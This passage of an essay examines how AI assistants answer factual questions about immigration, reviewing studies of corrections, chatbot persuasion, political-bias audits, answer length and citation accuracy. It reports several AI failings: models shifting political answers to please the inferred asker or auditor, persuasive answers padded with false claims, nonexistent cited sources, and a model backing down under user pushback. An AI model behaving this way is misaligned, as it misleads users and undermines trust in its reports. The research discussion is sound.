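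Even with its last sentence, the answer isn't neutral, because somebody chose to discuss crime and public money before anything else. But the reader can see that choice, and can disagree with the final judgement without disputing the conviction rate.

### Whether corrected facts change policy views

If people opposed immigration mainly because they had the facts wrong, a plain factual answer would also shift their views on policy. Americans do get some of the facts wrong. In one study that the political scientist John Sides describes on the site Good Authority, they estimated that 28% of the population was foreign-born, when the actual share was 12%.

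*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run in the United States over 11 years, on how people respond to learning immigrants' true share of the population. Participants given this information lowered their estimates of how many immigrants there were, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

A working paper by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) details four experiments. The table compares people who learned the correct share with people who only guessed it. The scale runs from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot), so a positive number means more support for restriction. The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference.

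| Survey | How people learned the share | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Correction after guessing | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | Information without a guess | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | Information without a guess | +0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, YouGov | Information without a guess | +0.04 | 0.10 |

Someone who had run only the 2008 survey would have concluded that facts make people more welcoming, while the first 2010 survey alone would have led them to conclude that facts make people less welcoming. The average of the last three results, weighted by precision, is +0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.16. For comparison, strong Democrats scored 0.58 lower than strong Republicans in the first 2010 survey. Telling people the share of immigrants in their own postal district made no clear difference either.

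Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, rather than the other way round. The simple model from the partner-visa example offers another explanation. Learning that the immigrant share is 12%, not 28%, should change the mind of someone who would be happy with 20%. But someone who thinks 12% is too high, or who never cared about the number, has no reason to change their mind.

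Some evidence suggests that facts about what immigrants do may matter more than facts about how many there are. In *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal summarise experiments they published in 2020. They gave Americans five statistics, which covered immigrants' unemployment and imprisonment as well as their numbers, and attitudes towards immigrants improved. The effect lasted at least a month, according to PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020). Views on policy changed less than feelings about immigrants. In an earlier version of the paper, the information didn't change policy preferences overall, although Republicans became more willing to increase legal immigration.

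Two European studies from 2020 showed even more clearly that people can learn the facts without changing their policy views. Oscar Barrera and co-authors showed 2,480 French voters misleading statements about refugees by the presidential candidate Marine Le Pen, official figures on the same points, both, or neither. The statements were persuasive, and adding the official figures improved voters' knowledge but didn't undo the effect on their policy conclusions or their support for Le Pen. Even the figures alone didn't reduce that support, perhaps because any mention of refugees made voters think about immigration. That would be less of a problem for an assistant, whose users have already raised the subject. In Denmark, Frederik Jørgensen and Mathias Osmundsen corrected people's beliefs about non-Western immigrants' numbers, crime and use of welfare. People accepted the figures but reinterpreted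 them and kept their policy views.

In the most recent study of this kind, *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans correct information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare. (Landgrave also co-wrote the Cato prison estimates.) They found little effect on attitudes, and blame "motivated reasoning and shifting goalposts". That may be unfair to some participants. Someone who opposes immigration because of both its cost and its effect on the national culture still has the second reason after learning that the cost is low. To an observer, this looks the same as shifting the goalposts. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking people beforehand which findings would change their minds.

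The working-paper version of *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* cites one notable exception, a 2020 study by Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth. They told Americans about research on the Mariel boatlift that found no harm to workers from immigration, and support for immigration rose. So the study, one of the clearest successes in changing policy views with facts, presented one side of an unresolved dispute as the finding, which a context-specified answer is supposed to avoid.

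These experiments support separating findings from policy conclusions. A plain finding rarely decides a policy question for the reader, so an assistant can report an unwelcome crime rate or fiscal cost with little risk of dictating the reader's conclusion. It also shouldn't expect better answers to end the argument about immigration, because people can learn what is true and still disagree about what to do, as Anna and Ben do.

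### Chatbots with an aim

Newer chatbot experiments find effects on policy views more often, but most of those chatbots were told to produce them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to argue for or against letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, depending on what the user already believed. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot told to be pro-immigrant with a video of a person making a similar case. The chatbots in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) appealed to shared identity rather than facts. None of these studies tested the effect of a straight answer to a user's question.

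Even conversations designed to persuade can have small effects. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a model hold long, sympathetic conversations that encouraged people to see things from an immigrant's point of view. Among 1,108 American adults, support for pro-immigration policies rose by 0.14 standard deviations, about as small as the effect that giving a range has on trust in a number.

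In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to move Americans towards moderate positions on immigration policy. A chatbot, human persuaders and a fixed text each moved people about 10 percentage points closer to the middle, and the differences between them were not significant. The content seems to have mattered more than the conversation, so a written answer could have as much influence as a chat. Walter counts a move to the middle as a success because polarization does damage. That view is reasonable, but it is also a kind of policy conclusion, and an assistant built on it would nudge everyone with firm opinions on either side towards the middle.

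In a related set of experiments on elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the most persuasive chatbots gave the most facts, and that those that gave the most information also made the most false claims.

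This is more worrying for the separation of findings from policy conclusions than the survey experiments are. One statistic seldom changes a view on policy, but many statistics chosen for a purpose can. An answer could keep opinion out of its findings, discuss policy in a separate, neutral sentence, and still steer the reader because the findings all point the same way. Readers discount information they suspect is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a warning that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. But readers need some reason to be suspicious, and neatly separating facts from policy might remove it.

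Before the assistant answers, a developer can guard against this by asking which finding someone with the opposite policy view would want to see, and including it if the evidence is good. For the partner visa, Anna would want to see the £109,000 figure, and Ben would want to know how many couples the income requirement keeps apart.

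## Whether people of different politics find such answers fair

Anna and Ben, who disagree about partner visas, could both accept the £109,000 figure and still disagree about whether the answer containing it was fair. Ben might object that the answer began with money. A developer who wants both to trust the assistant has to decide what "fair" means, and researchers use the word for at least three different measures.

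*Perceived slant* is the political lean that readers see in an answer, whether or not the answer is accurate. *Equal treatment* means the assistant puts the same effort into opposed requests, such as essays for and against a higher income requirement. *Accuracy* is whether the claims are true.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. An assistant that answered every question about immigrants and crime with "experts disagree" would probably look neutral and would treat everyone alike, but it would be wrong about American prisons. Google's overview gave false German percentages, presumably to left-wing and right-wing users alike, so it was even-handed but inaccurate. "No, that would be illegal" is the accurate reply to the rumour about council tenants, but someone who believes the rumour may suspect the assistant of covering something up.

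### What readers see as slanted

In May 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest study of perceived slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans make 180,126 assessments of the answers, about 18 each. As Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, participants compared two answers, judged whether one, both or neither was biased, and then gave the direction of any bias.

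*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times Google's, while the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. People saw OpenAI's o3 as left-leaning on 27 questions and neutral on three, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as neutral on 21, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three.

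Ratings like these depend on the raters as well as the answers. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects that people may give insincere, "expressive" answers to send a partisan message. That could have inflated the Republicans' ratings, but it is a poor explanation for the Democrats' ratings, because they had no obvious reason to accuse a chatbot of leaning their way.

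The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less slant, rated the answers as better and trusted them more. Interest in using the model again also rose, though only modestly among Republicans. In a later round, covering models released by late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted, as Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*. Each party was kinder than the other to answers slanted its own way, but still preferred the unslanted ones. (Hall advises Meta, which makes the Llama models, on unrelated matters.)

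This is encouraging for anyone who fears that people only want an assistant that agrees with them. But the neutral answers used more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", and Google's overview also described the question about evicting council tenants as "complex". Such language is reasonable on the death penalty, but a developer who trained a model to look neutral could also make it vague on questions that have a factual answer. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and said it was up to each individual to decide.

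It is doubtful how far the results apply to immigration statistics. One of the 30 topics was birthright citizenship, the rule that makes almost anyone born in the US a citizen. That is a question about what the law should be, so even a clear result wouldn't show how people react to a conviction rate. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, quotes two other questions of the same form, on whether the US should enact additional tariffs and whether the minimum wage should rise.

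Westwood, Grimmer and Hall say that most of their topics depend on values and that facts can't resolve them. They therefore don't think their respondents mistook plain facts for slant. For the same reason, the study can't show whether people would make that mistake. Hall told Harrison that the three planned to test questions with clear facts, and that an "I'll just tell you facts" tone might itself come across as bias.

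### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post built on this work but sorted answers by the arguments they contained. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, from Musk's company xAI. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 7%, and all its other answers gave both sides.

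The right-wing platform Gab built its chatbot Arya to be conservative, but in one test half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. On a political quiz given for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Arya scored at the far-right end of the scale. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or a chatbot trained to pick conservative options from a list may still produce left-leaning arguments when it writes its own answers.

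The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, in language for 14- or 15-year-olds. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* on the forum LessWrong repeats the test and then removes these restrictions. The last row of the table includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions with a fringe option, such as whether the US should conquer territory for its resources.

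| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

So most of the Post's result came from how it asked. Even the instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, though that effect was within the margin of error.

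However, the models still weren't neutral. When newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic graded the answers in the last row more strictly, they rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% as solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers as taking no side. A commenter on the essay points out that a model can present both sides every time and still consistently favour one of them.

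The 30-word limit leaves room for a short verdict but not for the other side, so answers to questions about values will often look one-sided. The limit is less of a problem for factual questions. This 29-word answer names the country, year, groups and measure: "In the US in 2024, an estimated 303 per 100,000 legal immigrants aged 18 to 54 were in prison, compared with 674 without legal status and 1,195 native-born Americans."

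The Post would probably still classify that sentence as a left-leaning argument with nothing on the other side. An equally accurate sentence about convictions in Denmark would count as right-leaning. The LessWrong essay makes a similar complaint about tariffs, where the evidence of harm leads to an answer that the Post scores as left-leaning. A test that counts sides can't distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate one when the evidence favours one side.

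### OpenAI and Anthropic grade themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which covers 100 topics in five wordings each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The charged liberal question about the Mexican border asks why the US is funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The other three are a milder question from each side and a neutral one about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

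A grading model then scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate side more than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Among the older models, o3 was the most biased, with a score of 0.138. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

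OpenAI's five kinds of bias do not include inaccuracy. OpenAI also left out web search, because finding and choosing sources involves separate systems. Google's overview probably went wrong at that stage. A reply that gave a British user German percentages could get an excellent score if it was calm and avoided opinions and loaded language.

OpenAI reports that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, which is a hundred times higher but still low.

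Anthropic tested equal treatment more directly by giving models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, on 150 topics and in nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The Claude models had an advantage over GPT-5 because they ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which include guidance to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without standing instructions.

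Equal treatment is a good standard for essays but a risky one for evidence. Suppose one user asks what research shows that immigrants in the US are *more* likely to be in prison than the native-born, and another asks what research shows that they are *less* likely. An honest assistant has much more evidence to offer the second user, and a grader looking for equally strong evidence in both answers might mark it down. If the questions were about Denmark, the assistant would have more to offer the first user. A better way to treat both users equally is to choose the country, period, population and method by the same rule, even if one answer then has stronger evidence than the other.

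Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves, because a model may not detect a bias it shares and the public is unlikely to trust a company's verdict on its own product. Hall and colleagues also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of real Americans. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) similarly found that models could make news more acceptable to people on the other side but overestimated how well they had done so.

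Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. This shows that the grading is consistent, but two models trained on much the same text could both miss the same thing. Brookings criticises both companies' tests as too opaque for outsiders to check. The criticism is fair to OpenAI, which published only examples of its questions, but harsh on Anthropic, which released its data and grading instructions.

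The table sets the tests side by side. The models changed between columns, so it compares companies only loosely.

| Company | How Americans saw its answers, 2025 | Even-handed with opposed requests, November 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About neutral | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | Left-leaning | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | Left-leaning | 94–95% | 43% |
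| OpenAI | Left-leaning | 89% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | About neutral in the first round | Not tested | 70% |

Google does well throughout. Grok came close to the top for equal treatment in the same year that Americans in Hall's later round rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. These results are compatible, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when asked what the country should do.

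American companies also have a commercial reason to care about these scores. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which seeks to limit the government to buying models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order covers only government purchases, but companies often sell the same model to the government and the public. If officials judged neutrality by how answers look to readers, an accurate crime figure that one party dislikes could meet the order's demand for truth but fail its demand for neutrality.

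### Answers that change with the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that a model's political lean depends heavily on who seems to be asking, which challenges the assumption behind all these tests that a model has one lean to measure. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 American opinion-survey questions that most divide the parties. Some versions of the questions opened with a single sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

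In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| What the model knows about the asker | Answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' (range across models) | Model thinks the asker wants the Democrats' answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

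When the models had no information about the asker, they answered much as if a Democrat were asking. When they were asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit the person they infer is testing them, but they don't dismiss the left-wing lean as an illusion, since it appeared in all six models.

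The opening sentence is ambiguous, though, because a model could take "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift, but argue that it can't explain all of it, because the models reported expecting a Democrat's answer even when nobody had mentioned a party. That is reasonable, but the expectations a model reports may not be what drives its answers.

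Their questions asked for opinions, and a model that changes its opinion to please someone may still give everyone the same conviction rate. But an assistant can also please people by choosing among accurate immigration statistics. Suppose two people in Leeds ask whether immigrants commit more sexual offences, and one has mentioned campaigning against racism while the other has complained about small boats. Non-citizens are under-represented among prisoners held for these offences but over-represented in convictions and cautions, so the assistant could give the first person only the prison figure and the second only the conviction figure. Both answers would be correct, but each would leave out the other figure.

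Naming the conditions should make this harder. Under the rule proposed earlier, both people would get both figures, because the choice of measure reverses the answer. The assistant could still vary the order and the tone. If it gave them different figures anyway, they could compare their answers and see that one counted prisoners and the other convictions, whereas two short verdicts would show them only that the assistant had contradicted itself.

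Some differences between the answers users get are legitimate. Someone who mentions voting for Reform UK reveals their country as well as their politics, and the assistant should take the country into account and ignore the politics. A test of whether politics affects the answers would therefore have to vary the user's politics while keeping the country the same.

No published study seems to have tested whether AI models answer more consistently when they state the country, period, population and method. Such a test would need few resources. Researchers could ask a model the same factual questions about immigration with a left-wing cue, a right-wing cue and no cue, both with and without an instruction to state these conditions. They would then count how often the country, population, period, measure or figure changed. They would also have to check each figure against its source, since a model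 could give the same wrong answer every time.

### When a caveat looks like an excuse

An assistant that gave everyone the same answer might still seem unfair to some people. Someone who thinks immigrants are dangerous may read "after adjusting for age" as an attempt to explain the problem away, while someone on the other side may read the unadjusted figure as a smear and the adjustment as a grudging afterthought. On this view, each condition gives both of them something else to object to, whereas a plain verdict would annoy only one.

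Research on the *hostile media effect* supports the worry. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper first studied it in the early 1980s. In their best-known experiment, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's Palestinian refugee camps, and each group thought the reports were biased against its side. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a literature review, reports that people perceive such bias whatever position an article takes, and that discussion with like-minded people can strengthen the perception. The effect also tends to be stronger in people who know more about the subject, so explaining the statistics better won't necessarily remove it.

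But the hostile media effect can't fully explain how people rate chatbots' answers. If it did, Democrats in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall would have seen a right-wing slant. They saw a left-wing one, though a weaker one than Republicans saw, so the ratings reflected something in the answers as well as the readers' politics. However, those answers may really have been slanted, whereas the hostile media effect is most troublesome when coverage is balanced, as a good context-specified answer should be.

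The experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, mentioned earlier, comes closer to testing a caveat. Before talking to ChatGPT about an economic misconception, some participants read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as the final authority. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and a third group got no message.

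The general caveat made no measurable difference. Without a message, the conversation reduced people's belief in the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The caveat changed that by 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.09, so it is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about a sixth. The stronger of two partisan warnings, which accounts for the 28% loss reported earlier, also cut the share of people who abandoned the misconception altogether from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw that warning argued back more instead of losing interest.

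This suggests that people can tolerate a modest statement of limits but are put off by the belief that the assistant belongs to the other side. The experiment on migration figures by van der Bles and colleagues supports this, since giving a range didn't lower trust any further among people who disliked immigration. Neither result covers the most provocative kind of condition, one that changes which group comes out worse. Unlike a warning that AI can be biased, which favours no one, an age adjustment that moves immigrants from above the native rate to below it clearly favours one side.

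Immigration may also be harder than other subjects. One of the six misconceptions was that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for an American. People who discussed it ended up about 0.3 points closer to their original belief than those who discussed whether buying American goods makes the country richer. Republicans who had received no message were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, so many of them would already be suspicious when they read a caveat about method.

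Wording can probably reduce the problem. "It's important to consider the context" sounds like an excuse. "Non-citizens are in prison at about the same rate as citizens overall, and at a lower rate than citizens of the same age" gives both results, so neither side has to look for a figure it suspects the assistant of hiding. It also treats findings the same way whether or not they favor immigrants. An assistant that adjusted for age only when this made immigrants look better would deserve the suspicion.

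It is an open question whether people of different politics would find such answers fair, but an experiment could settle it. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026), a study of climate misinformation in China, offers a suitable design. To look for a hostile reaction to AI, it varied whether a correction came from a foreign or a domestic chatbot and whether the chatbot disclosed its evidence. An immigration version could show the same finding to people who want more immigration and people who want less, with and without the country, period, population and method, and ask how slanted it seemed. Half the findings should favour each side, because readers who see these details as honest when they like a finding may see them as a trick when they don't.

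## What the added length costs and how it can be reduced

Naming the country, period, population and method makes an answer longer. A longer answer takes more time to read and can look more reliable than it is. How much this matters depends on how many words these details need, so it is worth answering one question at several lengths.

### One question at three lengths

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Do immigrants commit more crime in the United States?" A short verdict needs only 12 words:

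> No, immigrants commit less crime than people born in the United States.

An answer of 60 words has room for all four conditions:

> No. In the United States, immigrants are less likely to be in prison than people born there. In 2024, among adults aged 18 to 54, the estimated rate was 1,195 per 100,000 for people born in the country, 674 for immigrants without legal status and 303 for legal immigrants. The figures count people in prison, not all crimes committed.

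A 198-word answer can start with the same 60 words and continue:

> Census data don't record legal status, so researchers had to infer it. Other ways of inferring it put the rate for people without legal status at up to 957, while leaving out people in immigration detention lowers it to 356. In Texas, immigrants also had lower felony arrest rates than US-born citizens. From 2012 to 2018, the yearly rate per 100,000 was about 1,000 for US-born citizens, 800 for legal immigrants and 400 for people without legal status. For homicide, researchers disagree about whether people without legal status have a higher or lower rate than other Texans. These figures compare groups, so they don't show whether immigration raises or lowers crime in a particular town. How many immigrants the country should admit depends on your values as well as on crime rates.

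The figures come from the prison and arrest studies discussed earlier. In the table, a checkable claim is any figure or other statement that someone could look up and find to be false. The last two sentences of the long answer contain none, because they only explain what can't be concluded from the figures.

| | Short verdict | 60-word answer | 198-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions named | Country | Country, period, population, method | The same four, with a second period and a second measure |
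| Checkable claims | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Reading time at 240 words a minute | 3 seconds | 15 seconds | 50 seconds |

Cutting the long answer to 60 words removes the Texas arrest data, the dispute over homicide and the warning about towns. These omissions don't change the main answer. The cut also removes the sentence about immigration detention, which matters more because detention accounts for most of the gap between immigrants with and without legal status.

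The 12-word version loses far more. It omits the year and the size of the difference, combines two very different groups of immigrants, and presents a finding about prisoners as a claim about crime.

Language models tend to make this kind of change when they shorten a text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for summaries that dropped a quantity, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26–73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions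 more common.

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some probably were. But with immigration figures, even a change of tense can mislead. "The asylum-related group *was* heavily overrepresented among German suspects in 2017" is still true, but the rough ratio behind it has since fallen by nearly half.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

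In an experiment reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 Americans judged how likely a model's answers were to be right. The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about 9 words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

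People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the shortest. Guessing would give 50%.

The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and the questions were exam problems and trivia. The explanations also gave reasons to believe the answer, whereas a condition such as "The figures count people in prison, not all the crimes committed" is a reason to be a little careful with it. But a reader who skims 13 claims full of precise numbers may be impressed by them. An experiment that added conditions instead of reasons would show which effect is stronger.

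Errors may be harder to spot in very short answers as well as in long ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems with GPT-5 explanations of 42 to 150 words. Seven of the explanations ended in a planted error. The participants' estimated chance of spotting the error was 54% for medium-length explanations, 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones.

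That is only weak support for the 60-word answer, which is close in length to the median explanation (70 words). The seven wrong explanations were divided among three lengths, so each result rests on only two or three problems, and the errors in the medium-length explanations may just have been easier to spot. The margins of error also overlap.

People's stated preferences are also an unreliable guide to length. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of note-taking in which people preferred more help from AI because it took less effort, but did better on a test after a moderate amount of help.

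### Each added claim can be wrong

If each claim in an answer has a probability *q* of being right, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims is free of errors with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 97% (an invented figure), the short verdict, with one claim, is right 97% of the time. The 60-word answer, with five claims, is free of errors 86% of the time, and the 198-word answer, with thirteen, only 67% of the time. If *q* is 99%, the last two figures rise to 95% and 88%.

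Models may also get less accurate as they write more. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people at several lengths. Its claims were 94.5% correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If the claims were spread evenly, the second hundred words were about 90% accurate.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls in longer biographies because the model states what it knows best first and then runs out of reliable facts. They also tested whether one mistake leads to another by planting an error in the first sentence, and the rest of the biography was about as accurate as without it. When the model described things instead of people, accuracy fell only from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

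An assistant that searches the web doesn't rely on memory in the same way, but it can run out of good sources. Its errors on immigration are also likely to come in groups. If it retrieves a German table for a British question, every figure it copies will be wrong for that question, however many there are. Errors also differ in importance. A wrong figure for Texas wouldn't change the long answer's main conclusion, but the short verdict makes only one claim, so if that claim is false, the whole answer is wrong.

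Answers packed with facts can also persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a position on one of 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Across the ways of arguing that the researchers compared, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 percentage points towards the model's position.

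The extra facts were often less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness was correlated with the number of claims, whether true or false.

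If that slope held for ordinary answers, the eight claims that the 198-word answer adds to the 60-word one would move opinions by about 2.4 points. The effect would probably be smaller, because the slope comes from those models' one-sided arguments, while the long answer includes a dispute and two limits on its own figures.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, but it wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it reply at human speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, and coached debaters were as persuasive as it was. Some of that fall may be due to the slower replies rather than the word limit.

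### Polished answers and broken citations

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, published an audit in May 2026 that suggests long, well-presented answers may be risky. It put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum found that hidden factual errors were most common in the answers that looked most polished and seemed to have the best sources.

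This would be expected if the professional-looking answers were also longer and contained more claims that could be wrong. Counting errors per claim would show whether a professional look is itself a warning sign.

The audit's most quoted result is that answers about elections failed 90% of the time, but an answer could fail for bias or poor sources as well as inaccuracy. About 36% contained a factual error. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum's experts, reports more than 12,500 graded responses. Forum graded them with an AI model that it built with help from specialists, and it presumably benefits commercially from showing that chatbots need outside evaluation. Anthropic said that it would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies didn't comment.

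Readers often can't use a chatbot's citations to check its answer. In a study published in August 2026, Just Facts, an American research group with a conservative and libertarian outlook, gave paid versions of the same four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions. Each question was designed to draw out a false belief common on either the left or the right. The chatbots got 326 of 400 answers right, but Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) reports that only 46% of the 419 sources they cited existed and supported the answer. The rate was 57% for ChatGPT, 49% for Gemini, 44% for Claude and 32% for Grok. The rest included 104 pages that didn't exist and 77 that didn't answer the question.

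Anyone can easily check whether a page exists, so that part of the result doesn't depend on the group's politics. The scoring of the answers is more debatable. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that Just Facts marked all four chatbots wrong for placing the US violent crime rate in 2023 near a 50-year low, because Justice Department data show a 37% rise from 2020 to 2023. But a rate can rise that much from an unusually low year and still be near the bottom of its range. The two main American measures, a survey of victims and police records, also moved differently over those years. Grok made a less disputable mistake when it claimed that all illegal immigrants in the US have committed a crime by being there. Crossing the border illegally is a crime, but overstaying a visa is generally a civil offence.

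Just Facts acknowledges that its precise questions may have made the right answers easier to find, so chatbots could do worse on vague ones. In one of its examples, Claude was asked about deaths in the main trials of two COVID-19 vaccines and answered that the rate was higher in the vaccine group. Claude added a caveat that the difference wasn't statistically significant and that "overwhelming real-world evidence" had later reversed it. Just Facts agrees that the difference wasn't significant but says the claim about later evidence is false.

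"Reversed" was certainly a careless word, because there was no significant result to reverse. Whether the later evidence favours the vaccines is a separate question, and Claude's retreat when challenged doesn't settle it, since chatbots tend to agree with users who push back. The accurate half of the caveat would have been enough. Claude added a broader claim to sound balanced, and this gave its critics something to attack.

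### Answer first, with the country and year inside it

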